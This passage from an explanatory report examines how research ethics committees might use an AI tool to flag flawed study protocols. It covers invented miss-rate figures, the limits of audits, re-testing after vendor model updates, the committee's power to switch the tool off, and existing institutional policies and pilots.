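| Members read only the flagged protocols | The tool's 4 misses | 4 |
| Members read everything without the tool | 30% of 40 | 12 |
| Members read everything and confirm every correct flag | 30% of 4 | 1.2 on average |
| The same, but the tool's silence cuts members' detection of the other flaws to 30% | 70% of 4 | 2.8 on average |

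These figures are invented. The calculation assumes that members confirm all 36 correct flags and that the four flaws the tool misses are no harder for people to notice than the other 36. It also assumes that false alarms don't lead the committee to reject sound studies, and that all serious flaws count equally.

In this example, reading only the flagged protocols does better than reading every protocol without the tool. This weakens the case for having people read every protocol, but it assumes that the tool finds 90% of serious flaws in real applications, which no published test has shown any tool can do. If the tool missed 12 of the 40 flaws instead of four, the advantage would disappear.

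It would also disappear if members dismissed eight of the 36 correct flags. This could easily happen, because only 36 of the 128 flags (28%) are correct, and a member who has found nothing wrong in the last five flagged protocols may not look closely at the sixth.

Reading every protocol with the tool's help gives the best result, but it takes time. At 30 minutes each, the 372 unflagged protocols would take one reader 186 hours. This would catch 2.8 flawed studies on average, or one for every 66 hours of reading. If members read these protocols less carefully because the tool hadn't flagged them, they would catch only 1.2, or one for every 155 hours. That may be too much time for harmless surveys but well worth it for a drug trial. In the United States, a committee can choose to skip this reading only for some exempt studies, since all others need human review anyway.

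In the same example, if writing notes first kept members' detection of the unflagged flaws at 70% instead of 30%, 1.6 fewer flawed studies would pass each year. Whether notes have that effect is unknown.

### Why a clean audit proves little

Suppose the committee reads only the flagged protocols and wants to know what it is missing. Experts read a random 100 of the 372 unflagged protocols and find no serious flaws. Several of the 272 protocols that nobody read could still have serious flaws.

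If a share *p* of unflagged protocols had a serious flaw, the chance of finding none in an audit of 100 would be about (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. With *p* at 3%, that chance is just under 5%, so by the usual 95% standard the audit rules out only rates above about 3%. If 3% of the 272 unaudited protocols had a serious flaw, about eight flawed studies would have passed, twice as many as the example assumes.

In the example, a random sample of 100 protocols would include none of the four flawed ones 28% of the time. The experts may also overlook flaws. If they notice only 70% of them, as the members do, they would report a clean audit 43% of the time, and the upper limit would rise from about 3% to about 4%.

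A larger audit soon defeats the purpose of the tool. To bring the limit down to 1%, the experts would have to read about 300 unflagged protocols, most of the pile, and find no flaws.

Testing the tool on protocols with known flaws is more efficient. If it missed ten of 100 such protocols, the committee could estimate its miss rate at between about 5% and 18%. A committee that sees 40 flawed protocols a year would need two and a half years to collect 100, so several committees might have to pool theirs under strict confidentiality terms. The test would also include only flaws that somebody had noticed. An audit of unflagged studies can find new kinds of mistakes, so a committee should use both methods.

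### After a model update

A vendor can change a model without changing the name users see. The contract should require notice of updates and let the committee keep the old version while it tests the new one. The committee should also re-test the tool after anyone changes the policy collection or the prompt, which staff at Appalachian State University can edit themselves.

The committee could keep 50 old protocols with known flaws and 50 sound ones, and never give them to the vendor outside these tests. Staff would run the old and new versions on all 100, several times each, and compare the results flaw by flaw, because equal totals can hide a change. For example, both versions might find 45 of the 50 flaws, but the five that the new one misses might all involve children.

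An update may improve a model's performance on some tasks and leave it unchanged on others, as Fukataki and colleagues found with two OpenAI models, so a re-test should cover each task the committee relies on. Running 100 protocols three times on two versions would produce 600 assessments, and people would have to judge many of them. A committee that can't do this after every update should update less often.

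### Who can switch the tool off?

No published policy appears to specify who may end an ethics committee's use of an AI tool. The Government of Canada's national research ethics policy, *TCPS 2 (2018)*, makes committees independent in their decisions and accountable to the highest body that established them. Requiring a committee to ask the executive who bought the software for permission to stop using it would fit poorly with that independence.

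The chair should be able to suspend the tool immediately, for example after a data leak, an unannounced update or a case where it missed a serious danger. It should be restarted only if the committee votes to do so after seeing new test results. The institution should also be able to stop the tool, because it is responsible for data security, but it shouldn't be able to make the committee use it. Any member should be free to review a study without the tool.

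An outside specialist could help with these decisions. Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* includes a guide to bringing an AI expert into a review programme to advise on whether, when and how to use AI for tasks such as sorting applications. The expert shouldn't work for the vendor, and the committee should still make the choice.

The power to switch a tool off is useful only if the committee can work without the tool. If a university has cut its review staff from six to two because of the software, suspending it could delay every study for months, and the chair would be under pressure to keep using a faulty tool. The tool's cost therefore includes keeping enough staff to return temporarily to ordinary review.

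### Policies and pilots so far

Institutions have written much more about applicants' use of AI than about their own. Ohio University's *Guidance on Use of AI for the IRB Submission Process* warns that researchers who use AI to answer questions one at a time often describe different procedures in different parts of the same application, and that AI-written consent forms often lack required information. No university appears to have a comparable policy on how committee members use AI in their reviews. Even Advarra, a commercial reviewer whose executives helped write the call for guidelines, states only the general principle that people must make the final decision.

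The nearest pilot with published results comes from animal research. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* describes how researchers at the University of Pittsburgh used models from OpenAI and Google to look for common errors in animal research protocols. On average, at least 80% of the reported errors were real, compared with 28% in the example above. The 80% figure doesn't show how many errors the systems missed. The models had trouble with information in tables, such as how much pain a procedure would cause. Human experts still reviewed every protocol afterwards.

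England's Health Research Authority (HRA) has run a trial closer to ethics review. In *AI and the HRA* (2024), its chief executive, Matt Westmore, wrote that it was testing AI in specific review processes, using past applications with the applicants' approval. He expected to share the results within months and hoped to run a larger pilot in 2025, but no results appear to have been published. The HRA is well placed to run a convincing test, because it reports that UK committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025. If 8% of them had a serious flaw, as in the example, one year would provide about 320 test cases.
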